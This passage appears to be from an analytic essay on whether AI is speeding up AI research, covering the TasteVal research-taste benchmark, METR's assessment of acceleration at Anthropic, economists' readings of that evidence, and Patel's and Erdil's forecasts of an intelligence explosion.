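Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured whether AI is getting better at research taste, which they define as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They tested the last two. Each of their eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training text. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100, and the model uses the resulting report to choose the next experiment. It can use 40 hours of chip time.

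Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If a model reaches that score in 20 hours of chip time instead of 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The multiplier has been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If it stayed at 2.3, it would make little difference to the bottleneck, but if the faster trend continued for a year, better choice of experiments would let the same chips do the work of 16 times as many.

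There are several reasons to be cautious about extending the trend. The models' final scores, as opposed to the time taken to match a human, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and the pace has not increased. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Company researchers often work without a clear score. The tasks also needed only one chip, so they show little about experiments on very large models.

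Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how original they were. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive on tasks of this length. It does mean we can't tell from this test whether AI could discover something as important as the Transformer.

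To illustrate, Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. The chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also put the rate into Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range if AI directs all the experiments and no money goes to human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself in much less of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

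### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

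Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

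Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for the argument about compute, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the parts Anthropic removed.

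Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than twofold if it doubled the company's overall progress. Overall progress also depends on training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If σ is 1 and researchers and experiments matter equally, the researchers' work must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up.

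Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so AI's true share could be higher.

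METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's hardware was growing rapidly throughout the period. A company with a fixed stock of chips might have seen a much smaller effect. We would learn more from comparing research teams that had the same AI tools but different amounts of compute for experiments.

### Thinking and experiments

Whether hardware limits self-improvement depends partly on where new knowledge about AI comes from. In this respect, AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, but they can run the test on a computer, so it can be fast if there are enough chips.

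*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research is close to the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels. AI companies mostly want methods that improve a measurable result, even if nobody understands why they work. A system that persistently combines ideas from neighbouring fields could find many such methods. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, the ideas were already available, but nobody had put them together. However, such cases are easier to recognise in hindsight, and researchers at the time would also have had to test the wrong combinations.

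The comment *Research is exploration* argues that experiments are needed because researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, directly or through other people's accounts. As the field moves on, old experience becomes a less reliable guide, so an AI would need new results to keep its judgement up to date. On this view, taste is a kind of stored knowledge, and thinking harder can get more out of it only while the old results still apply.

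Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can predict an experiment's result without running it, a skill that could settle whether AI could improve quickly with hardware held fixed. They gave models over 1,100 descriptions of experiments, along with several earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict the score. The baseline is a simple rule that repeats the last score, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline and that limit, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Each experiment that an AI can predict correctly leaves more chip time for one that it can't. But because the models saw earlier results from the same project, the test doesn't show how well they would do on a design unlike any before it.

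Even if AI improved its own software very quickly, its knowledge of other fields might lag. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities are enough for AI to keep improving its own software. Better software would also help AI use Bostrom's content overhang, but it could not supply the results of experiments nobody has run.

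### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expected automated research to fit so much progress into a year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, who worked on some of the 2024 estimates of r, expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

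Fairly small changes to the feedback model can shift its forecast by more than a decade. Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2028, and matching the best experts in every field then requires a thousandfold improvement in software. If the first doubling takes three months and r is 1.2, AI reaches that level in the summer of 2029. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 0.8, it does so in the spring of 2040. Current evidence can't rule out either value of r.

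These dates only illustrate the model, and neither man derived his forecast this way. Patel's forecast requires a large initial speed-up, few delays from experiments, and gains that spread from AI research to every other field. A date like Erdil's could follow if any one of these conditions failed. Growth in hardware would make both calculated dates earlier. Full automation might still take longer than in the model, because it includes physical work, for which companies would have to build robots.
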